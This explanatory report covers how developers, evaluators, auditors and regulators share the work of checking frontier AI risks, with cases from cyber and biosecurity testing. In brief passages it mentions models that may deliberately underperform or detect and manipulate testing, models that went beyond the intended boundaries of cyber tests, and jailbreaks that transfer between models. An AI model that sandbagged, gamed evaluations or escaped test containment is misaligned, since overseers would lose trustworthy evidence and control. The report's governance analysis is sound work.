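# How evaluators, regulators and developers divide the work of verifying technology risks

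## Who checks a technology's risks, and in what steps

Verifying a technology's risks means using evidence to check claims about what it can do, how it behaves, and how well its maker controls it. People outside the firm already check cars, aircraft, food supply chains and company accounts in this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that in many such fields outside checks began only after a major disaster, and that advanced AI still gets less outside checking than these fields do. Governments and companies are now deciding who should check AI, especially frontier models, which are at or near the most capable level available.

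### The actors and the kinds of check

A developer builds the technology and usually knows most about it. An evaluator measures what a system can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set requirements, demand information or impose penalties. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when AI developers routinely evaluate their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, but it is an evaluator and has no regulatory powers.

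The checker's closeness to the developer also matters. In first-party checking, the developer tests its own product. In second-party checking, a contractor does so on the developer's behalf. A third party is neither of these, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) distinguishes it mainly by its lack of commercial and contractual ties. Industry uses the term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of AI developers, says "third-party" assessors can supply extra expertise or capacity when a developer's own team is short of it, a role that is hard to distinguish from a contractor's.

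Evaluation, audit and certification are easy to confuse. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on the stated information or know that the organisation meets a standard. Certification adds a formal pass from an authorised body, and something such as permission to sell usually depends on it.

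If a model breaks into a test network in all 12 attempts, that is an evaluation result. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests its own rules require, reported them accurately and then did what the rules require. A company with a very dangerous model could pass that audit if its rules provide for such a model. A certificate would reduce all of this to a yes or no, which is convenient for buyers but leaves out how much the checker could see.

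### The chain of work

Whoever does the checking, the work runs through seven steps:

1. Choose the risks, meaning the harms that are worth testing for.
2. Set the thresholds: the levels of capability or risk at which a stated action is due.
3. Write the tests.
4. Collect the evidence, by running the tests and by looking at records and talking to staff.
5. Judge whether the evidence shows that the system has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough.
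6. Decide whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw the system.
7. Publish the results to those who need them, and enforce the rules against those who break them.

In practice, the steps repeat. A worrying test result during development can force a decision about a company's internal use of a model weeks before anyone decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, shows who does what today when a new model might help with cyberattacks. OpenAI chose this risk by including cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for which risks it tests and what it will do at each level of danger. Legislators have recently begun to help choose risks too. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes an Illinois law of July 2026 that defines "catastrophic risks" as incidents in which a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property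 damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or escape from its developer's control.

OpenAI also set the threshold, which it explained on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model counts as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

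OpenAI supplied evidence from internal evaluations and expert assessments, while AISI tested the models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a practice network for attackers) that it built itself. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range imitates a company network whose design has passed a security review, and nobody planted a way in. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra solved the range, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. These results fit OpenAI's description of a Critical model fairly well, but the range is one network, far fewer than the "many" systems in that description. AISI was also measuring performance on its own range, not whether the models met OpenAI's definition.

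OpenAI judged the model's risk itself. On the evening of 6 August, its staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical capability. The company paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Four weeks later, OpenAI released the model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which rated it Critical and described the added protections. The company also made the release decision and set its terms. Shortly before, it had announced that a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first, followed by more people doing defensive work, through a separate access programme.

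Public law applies mainly at the last step. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to post a transparency report before they release a new frontier model. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations. They must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In Britain, AISI published its cyber results on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra was released and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was. The NCSC, the country's cyber security agency, told organisations to reassess their resilience.

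Outsiders wrote some of the tests and collected some of the evidence, and a state law governed some of the publishing. OpenAI set the threshold, judged the results against it and decided on the release.

### Why nobody can do all of it

The developer does a large share of the checking for good reasons. Its staff know how they trained the model, can run it without safeguards and see it months before anyone else. They also work for a company that wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and say it puts safety teams under pressure to narrow the scope of a review, or to sign off early to keep a launch date. The Astra case is some evidence against the most cynical reading, since OpenAI announced an unwelcome finding about its own model within a day of reaching it. Whether the added safeguards were good enough for a release four weeks later is a harder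 question, and readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account to answer it.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, argue for third-party assessment because even an honest company can disclose only what it knows. No developer fully understands the risks of a technology this new that people are adopting this fast. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or hires. They have a wider range of backgrounds and disciplines, which helps in finding blind spots, and they have no commercial stake in the results. Bommasani and colleagues also expect verified disclosure to change how companies compete, since a firm with poor safety practices would stand out. As a historical warning, they cite energy companies that had insights into climate effects but did not fully share them with policymakers.

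The competitive effect is a prediction. The other advantages are real, but a single evaluator seldom has them all. The thousands of willing testers can use only the public version of a model, and developers' terms of service often forbid safety research even on that version. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a guarantee that companies would not ban or sue people who test in good faith. Few evaluators have more access than the public. Those who do usually get it through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the developer can then heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

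Cost also limits what outside evaluators can test. One evaluator interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to test whether models can exploit serious unpublished flaws. That would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Regulators can compel developers to provide what evaluators have to ask for, but they lack staff. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed, and Bommasani and colleagues also assume that government resources are limited. Hiring will not fix this quickly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit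 team needs someone to match every role on the development team, or that role goes unaudited. Britain gathered specialists in AISI, but AISI cannot stop a release.

### How a division of labour fails

When several bodies divide the work of checking risks, a step can be left to nobody, two bodies can do the same step, or information can be lost when one body hands over to the next.

The Illinois law probably assigns no one to check whether a developer set its thresholds in the right place. The legislature defined the risks, each developer writes its own framework, and the auditor confirms only that the developer followed it. Krywko reports that there is also no agreed standard for what makes an audit rigorous.

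Outside tests also usually come just before a public launch, but a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want to test during training instead. OpenAI's pause in August supports their case. The company judged some of its internal work with Astra too loosely secured to continue, and did so before the outside testing it promised.

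Repeating a step is sometimes worth the money, because if an outsider tests the same model by a different method and gets the same answer, everyone has more reason to believe it. Duplicate paperwork doesn't add this confidence. California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The three laws are largely alike, which limits the paperwork burden for now. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to harmonise their rules for this reason.

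Lost information is probably the most damaging of these faults, because the check still appears to have taken place. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested it but could not properly verify the final configuration of its safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that the company did not have to act on AISI's findings.

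A later biology test went much better. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early variant, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio received launch-candidate versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The evaluator saw something close to the real product and the developer had time to respond, but both depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

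Findings can also reach only the developer. A trick for getting around one model's refusals often works on other companies' models, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that no system exists for passing such a discovery to everyone who needs it. Published results can also be misread. AISI's cyber figures describe what the models can do with safeguards off, and a reader who misses that condition will think they show what any customer can do. OpenAI has argued that evaluators should state in each report whether they were testing a capability, a safeguard or a comparison between models.

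### From self-testing to audit laws

Frontier AI companies first checked their own models, with some help from invited experts. Governments later began testing models too, under voluntary agreements with the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to November 2023, and a US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models before release. Both found problems that developers then fixed.

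The first audit laws came in 2026. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July, becoming the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). On 9 September California enacted two laws. One contains criteria for designating private verification organisations, and the other sets up a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Voluntary arrangements continue alongside the laws. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work within the company as "embedded assessors". Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry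 it won't be enough*, 2026).

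## Deciding which risks to measure and what result should count

Auditors and embedded assessors can check only what someone has already decided to look for. That decision usually starts with a public worry, such as AI helping terrorists make a biological weapon. It has to end with a test and a result that would count as alarming. This takes several steps, and in AI different organisations now handle different steps.

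### From a harm to a threshold

Deciding what to measure starts with naming a harm. A threat model then describes who would cause it and how. Testers use the threat model to work out which capability would let that person succeed, and they write a test for it. A threshold sets which test results call for action.

The excerpts from Meta's safety framework in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show most of these steps. One listed harm is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In a matching threat scenario, a small cell of such people becomes able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model assessed under Meta's framework, identifies two capabilities that would help the cell: knowledge of the subject, and skill at designing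 and troubleshooting experiments. The testers used public and private evaluations to measure both capabilities. Meta's moderate and high thresholds depend on "uplift", the extra help a model gives towards a threat scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario.

Even here, the tests focus on biological agents, although the harm includes chemical weapons. The testers also write that their suite does not cover every capability that could matter in real use. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar gap. Its policy at the time covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no internal or external evaluation for chemical risk. Someone who reads only the final rating would probably assume that it covers both chemical and biological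 risks.

More risks can be missed when different organisations handle different steps. California's legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law then asks each large developer to describe its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean roughly existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the legal definition to separate compliance documents. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's definition, but might fall well below the one in Anthropic's main policy.

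Thresholds can also fail to specify the attacker's skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds that leave unclear whether a novice or an expert is using the model. An evaluator who assumes a novice may find little risk, and the developer may then treat that result as if it also covered experts. Thresholds for biological weapons tend to be clearer about this. Anthropic's refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft's distinguishes experts with a PhD from people of medium skill.

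Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI's biology threshold is based on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is a world with only the best models of 2023. If a developer instead compares each new model with the latest rival systems, every release looks like a small step, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can lead companies to accept risks they should find intolerable. This is a good argument for a fixed baseline. But as people use AI for more of their work, it will get harder to find out what attackers could do without it, and evaluators may have to run controlled studies with volunteers instead.

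### Who sets the priorities now

Developers make most of these decisions. Of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered biological weapons, ten covered offensive cyber operations and six covered the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation of people. Like most of those frameworks, *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has no category for manipulation. It rates the Beam model's effect as "Limited" in four categories (biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control).

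Developers seldom explain why they leave a risk out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they document their reasons for excluding risks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got above 10%. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, including that it be plausible, severe and measurable, but they don't show why the excluded risks fail them. Requiring a risk to be measurable can also exclude one that nobody has built a test for, which leaves evaluators with little reason to build the test.

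Legislators set priorities when they define catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, AI companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This was reasonable, since the companies had published detailed plans before most governments had. But because the laws drew on the frameworks, finding the same risks in both is weak evidence that those are the right risks.

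Outside evaluators have some influence through what they can test and what others will pay for. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with non-public access concentrate on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks and on whether models deceive people. Few had examined whether a developer's safeguards are good enough against a clearly defined threat. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supported the outside evaluators, and this funding was much more concentrated than chance would produce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that when outside testing happens mainly because a company opts in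 or pays, evaluation as a whole comes to serve a narrow, developer-centred purpose.

Outsiders also evaluate AI systems without a developer's invitation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' own reports with third-party evaluations. Developers reported little on bias and environmental effects, and that reporting had declined, while third parties covered social impacts more broadly. So some neglected risks do get tested, mostly by people who have no say in a release.

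Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured another gap, between common benchmarks and the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act, which lists capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should examine. The researchers had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks according to that list. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions were about the tendency to make things up and 31.2% about unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own. However, the six benchmarks were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers' survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, but the count left those tests out. The result is a good reason to reject a general benchmark score as evidence about loss of control,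 but it does not show that nobody tests for that risk.

Even areas that get plenty of attention have gaps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systematic tests of how reliably AI agents work are limited and lack common standards, and some failures may show up only in real use.

The public has had almost no part in these choices. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, interviewed developers, evaluators, academics and officials in early 2024 and asked nearly all of them whether they involved affected communities in their evaluations. He reported in Frazier, Jones and Patja's *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (2024) that almost everyone said no. Jones wanted these communities to help decide which risks to test for and how much risk is acceptable, which technical expertise alone cannot settle.

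### Why regulators and evaluators wait for each other

Jones also heard companies and academics complain that regulators weren't telling them which evaluations were needed. Without that guidance, he said, testers pursue whatever interests them most. Regulators, in turn, can hardly require a test that nobody has built. Jones thought the tests available in 2024 were far from good enough to certify a model as safe, and that regulators should consider using tests for this only after researchers had developed better ones.

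The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for strong arguments instead, and concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

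U.S. federal documents often name a risk without saying much more about it, which gives evaluators little to design a test from. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found 123 federal documents that mention AI with dangerous capabilities, of which 40 cover the subject well. It found 38 that mention AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, of which 10 cover it well.

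Inconsistent vocabulary makes these decisions harder. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six research traditions that often work in isolation. Developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use the term to mean tests of whether it can do a job. The EU AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

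The complaint is less fair than it was in 2024. The EU's Code now requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Government institutes have also built tests without waiting for a law, as AISI did with its cyber range. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with such institutes. The voluntary federal testing that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also partly aimed at cybersecurity. The loop is weakest in cybersecurity, where governments already know what they want to find out.

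For other risks, a regulator could break the loop just by stating the harm, the attacker and the comparison, without designing a test. It could ask, for example, whether a model makes a person with a biology degree more likely to complete a dangerous procedure than the tools available in 2023 would. Evaluators could then compete over how to answer the question, and everyone would know what counted as a good answer.

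### Letting developers write the first risk model

At a 2026 workshop, 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance discussed who should connect test results to real harm. Jackson and colleagues wrote up the discussion and added their own analysis. They limited the scope to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control, excluding bias and job losses.

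The experts discussed risk models, which estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be. A simple one multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 200 attacks a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If a new AI model raises the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 2%, the expected damage triples to $300 million. If defenders then use AI to push the success rate back to 1%, the expected damage falls to $150 million. The AI model's score on a hacking test could be the same in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that capabilities are sources of risk, and that the harm also depends on attackers, targets and defences.

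Real risk models are harder to build. One method splits an attack into steps and estimates the chance of success at each, using past incidents and the judgement of experts who have seen the AI model's test scores. Another maps causes and defences as a network and calculates the probability that the risk crosses a set threshold. Few of these estimates are based on good data. Participants favoured keeping several models with different assumptions, because models that give different estimates of the total damage can still show that the same safeguard helps most.

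Some participants wanted developers to supply at least the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators could then validate, challenge or extend with independent information. This approach has several advantages. The developer knows the most about its system, and outsiders would get a definite set of claims to challenge instead of a paragraph about "meaningful uplift". The company that profits from the product would also pay for the first draft.

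Outsiders may spend their time correcting the developer's numbers and never ask which scenarios are missing. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound is useful for comparing safeguards but is poor support for a claim that a system is safe. "Extend" is therefore probably the most important word in the proposal, because an evaluator who may only check the developer's calculations would leave the developer to decide which risks to measure.

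### Making the assumptions explicit

*Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier proposed a requirement that would make such challenges easier. It argues that regulation should require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Barnett and Thiergart question the common inference that if evaluators could not get a model to do the test tasks, it probably lacks dangerous capabilities and is safe to release. That inference holds only if at least three things are true.

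Evaluators need to think of every relevant threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify saying they have done so, if they can find every route that malicious people could find. That is hard when the attacker may be a state, and much harder when the AI system itself is the danger, since it might find routes that no human has considered.

The safer or simpler task used in a test must also be a good proxy for the dangerous one. Failing the test supports a claim of safety only if a model that can't do the proxy task can't do the dangerous one either. For example, a model that can't write a certain kind of attack code from scratch might still carry out the attack with code it finds online, so its failure to write the code would be little evidence of safety.

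Finally, the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. For misuse, they can try to get ahead of attackers by testing a version without safety training and giving it extra training on the task, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model that might act on its own, they need to get close to its true limit, and the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify assuming that evaluators have done this for autonomous capabilities. Anthropic's policy mentions that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

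Claims about future models need further assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for a milder version of a dangerous ability and to stop when it appears. This works only if the milder version must appear before the dangerous one, and if the gap between them is long enough for someone to notice. Barnett and Thiergart write that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present.

All of this applies mainly to reassuring results. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cyber range, so there was no need to ask whether AISI had tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability. It was still uncertain whether success on the range carries over to real networks. A regulator should therefore ask different questions when a model fails a test than when it passes, and a list of assumptions would help it do so.

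One objection is that developers cannot meet the standard. Barnett and Thiergart admit that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today, and they accept that development of high-risk systems should therefore stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Applying that rule to autonomous AI now would amount to a moratorium. Supporters would say this is right when nobody can show that a system is safe, while opponents would say that missing evidence is a poor reason to stop a useful technology. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and better evaluations would narrow that disagreement only slowly.

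Another of Anthropic's reasons against stopping is that if one careful developer pauses, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is a serious objection to a voluntary pause, but it has less force against Barnett and Thiergart, who want a legal rule for every developer within its reach. Developers abroad could still continue.

The objection barely affects the first half of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, because a developer can state an assumption that it cannot justify, and a regulator would especially want to know about those. For weak cases, they also suggest a more modest rule, that developers keep running the evaluations but draw no conclusion beyond the specific tests. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveys 20 evaluation reports, proposes that such reports state their justification, limitations and assumptions. The workshop's participants suggested tracking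 the evidence for each assumption in a risk model, and the confidence in it, so that the model's maintainers know what to revisit when something changes. Disclosure alone could easily become boilerplate. The Code World Model testers said that their suite was not comprehensive, but that statement is of limited use unless someone is entitled to ask what is missing and expect an answer.

### How six evaluators can miss half the risks

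Good tests can still leave some risks unmeasured if each evaluator chooses separately which risks to test. In a hypothetical case, six evaluators each pick one of six risks, independently and with equal probability. The chance that nobody picks a given risk is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, so on average they cover 6 × (1 − 0.33), or about 4.0 risks.

Now suppose that each evaluator has a 50% chance of picking cyber, because that is where the funding and ready-made tests are, and a 10% chance of picking each of the other five risks. Someone almost certainly tests cyber, but each other risk has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of going untested. On average, coverage falls to about 3.3 risks, and three of the six evaluators work on cyber.

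| Arrangement (illustration) | Average number of risks covered, out of six |
|---|---|
| Six evaluators, even choice | 4.0 |
| Six evaluators, half the picks go to cyber | 3.3 |
| Twelve evaluators, half the picks go to cyber | 4.6 |
| Six evaluators, two of them funded to test two different neglected risks, the rest lean to cyber | 4.0 |
| Six evaluators, each assigned a different risk | 6.0 |

Real evaluators can test more than one risk, and they do not choose independently. They may read each other's work and avoid repeating it, or they may study the same subject because they share funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that funding is concentrated, which makes the second possibility more worrying.

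The count also gives all six risks equal weight. If cyber accounted for half of the total danger and each other risk for a tenth, the evaluators who favour cyber would cover about 73% of the danger, against 67% for those who choose evenly. Evaluators may therefore have good reason to concentrate on the same risk, and some of the repetition is a useful check. Whether favouring cyber is a mistake depends on how the danger is divided among the risks, and developers' unexplained exclusions are a poor guide to that.

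### Steering evaluators towards neglected risks

A public priority list is the cheapest remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is a recent example for research, and its topics include loss-of-control assessment and secure evaluation infrastructure. A list for testing would help most if it also showed who is already working on what, so that evaluators could avoid crowded subjects. A list that only ranked the risks could lead even more evaluators to work on the top one. Publishing a list also doesn't fund the work or oblige anyone to do it.

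Assigning topics to evaluators can guarantee that all of them are covered, which is why the last row of the table reaches 6.0. But somebody needs the authority to assign them, and evaluators are not interchangeable. A biosecurity group, for example, cannot simply switch to testing for manipulation. Informal specialisation is also unreliable, because priorities change. In 2024 Jones expected the British institute to keep focusing on national security and thought the American one might look more at discrimination and social effects, but cybersecurity has since become an American priority too.

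An audit can fail if officials poorly define what it should cover. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor could have met every requirement of the law and still missed what mattered to job applicants.

Grants are slower but can create expertise that does not yet exist. The European policy research group interface wants the EU and its member states to build up third-party assessment through competitions, grants and other funding. Judging from the table, the purpose of the funding matters a great deal. Doubling the number of evaluators from six to twelve without changing their preferences raises coverage from 3.3 to 4.6. Directing two of the original six to neglected risks raises it to 4.0.

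Directed grants therefore look like the best first step for most neglected risks, with a public list to show where the gaps are. Assignments make more sense for the few risks that a government thinks someone must test before every major release. Funders can also make mistakes, and if the same few people choose the grants, they may only replace one narrow set of priorities with another. Jones's interviews suggest that giving the people who would bear the risks a say in what goes on the list could reduce that danger.

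## Deciding who writes the tests, runs them and judges the results

Once someone has chosen a risk to measure, someone has to write the test, run it on a model and decide what the result means. Developers often do all three. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that self-checking is the default in the jurisdictions it covers, and that any independent checkers get involved at certification, not during development. Researchers have proposed several other ways to divide the work, but all of them face the difficulty that a model's test results depend on the tools and instructions around it, which its developer usually understands best.

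### Four ways to write a test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, concentrate on the writing. They compare four arrangements.

A government institute can write the test alone. It can then use classified information, keep the work secure and stay independent of AI companies, but working alone takes a lot of public resources and does little to build up other evaluators. The institute can instead hire outside specialists and write the test with them. It gains expertise and can still watch the work closely, but coordination takes time and money.

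A third option is to give grants to outside groups, which work independently. This brings more people into the field and lets them try experimental methods and replicate each other's results, but the funder knows less about the quality of the work. Finally, the developer can write the test, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. This is cheap and draws on a lot of expertise, but the developer has an interest in a favourable result.

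The memo's abstract promises nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements, but its list numbers only eight. The first four concern the risk and the others concern the method:

1. Expertise in the risk. Even a simple quiz about virology may need virologists to write it.
2. Sensitive information. Some weapons tests need classified data, which private firms can rarely use on a large scale. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this, since much of the work on biological tests needs no clearance.
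3. Urgency. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest author should write one.
4. Incentives. The more important it is to prevent a harm, the more the author's interests should favour preventing it.
5. Access to the model. Some tests work on any model, while others need repeated trials on a particular one. If the developer will let anyone download the model and retrain it, the author needs to be able to retrain it too.
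6. Cost, including data, experts and computing.
7. Expertise in the method, such as how to prompt a model or study its inner workings.
8. Verifiability, meaning how easily a public body could check that the test works.

The memo's worked examples also rate how uncertain the risk is, which may be the missing ninth criterion.

In the sorting procedure, officials first ask who has the skills, clearances, access and money to write the test. They then ask which of these candidates is most suitable, considering who would be fastest or most efficient and who is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, officials should also ask whether a public body would notice if the finished test didn't work, and how long that would take.

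### Sorting three tests

One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for making advanced biological weapons. Whoever writes it may need classified information, government weapons experts and nearly full access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that a public body should write this test in-house. UK AISI likewise argues that state evaluators have a special ability to build national security information into their tests.

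This answer assumes that the public body can get access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A developer can therefore influence who counts as "capable" in the first step, before anyone considers independence.

A small change to the weapons test also changes who should write it. A test of whether a model helps novices by explaining public information could compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't, which requires no secrets or special access. For this test, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest funding several third parties and perhaps requiring companies to write their own tests that others can check. A rule such as "governments write the biology tests" would therefore be too crude, because tests for the same harm can suit different writers.

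Their cyberattack example gets the same recommendation. It is a black-box test, meaning the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Experts work both inside and outside government, and most of the information is unclassified. But AISI's Zero Energy range is more demanding because it required versions of the models without cyber safeguards, and ordinary customers cannot get those versions.

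The ability to contain a test also matters here, though it isn't among the eight criteria. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside partners. If third parties must be able to contain such an exercise to count as capable, far fewer qualify to run one. The others could still write the attack tasks for a government institute or a well-equipped evaluator to run.

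The memo has no example involving harm to ordinary chatbot users. One would be a test of whether long conversations with a chatbot make anxious people feel worse. The right experts are clinicians and social scientists, most of whom work outside AI companies. The test requires no classified information, and anyone can use the product. It is fairly urgent because people are already using the chatbot. A company that earns more when people chat for longer has little incentive to find a problem. Under the procedure, the test should quite clearly go to third parties funded by grants.

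Third parties would still lack some of the evidence. They can recruit volunteers and follow them for months, but only the developer has records of how millions of customers use the chatbot. The best arrangement is probably for an outside group to design the study and specify the usage data it needs, and for the developer to supply that data in anonymised form.

Who writes the tests also affects which users get studied. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites evidence that people from the Global South are underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impact. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version, use and group of users that the evaluator examined. A regulator would therefore learn little about teenagers elsewhere from a reassuring study of adults in one rich country.

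### When the criteria conflict

Urgency and incentives are the criteria that conflict most sharply, and the most worrying risks are often both urgent and severe. If a new model suddenly shows a dangerous ability, the urgency criterion favours its developer, which has the model and the staff and can probably write a test within days. But the harm may also be severe, and then the incentives criterion favours a public body, which might need months.

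Access and cost are also often reasons to give the work to the developer. The need for secrecy is a reason to give it to the government, but secrecy makes verification harder because few outsiders can examine a classified test. If officials write a bad test, it could stay in use for years without anyone noticing.

The memo gives no weights for settling these conflicts. Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework is not detailed enough to settle every decision, and that some of its inputs, such as the size of particular risks, need more research. Two officials could follow the procedure honestly and choose different parties to write the tests.

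Verifiability is probably the best tie-breaker, because if outsiders can inspect and repeat a test, they can find and correct its author's bias. For urgent risks, a regulator could accept the developer's test as a stopgap while paying someone more independent to replace it by a fixed date. The memo allows for a combination of authors, though not specifically for this sequence.

### Separating the writing, the running and the judging

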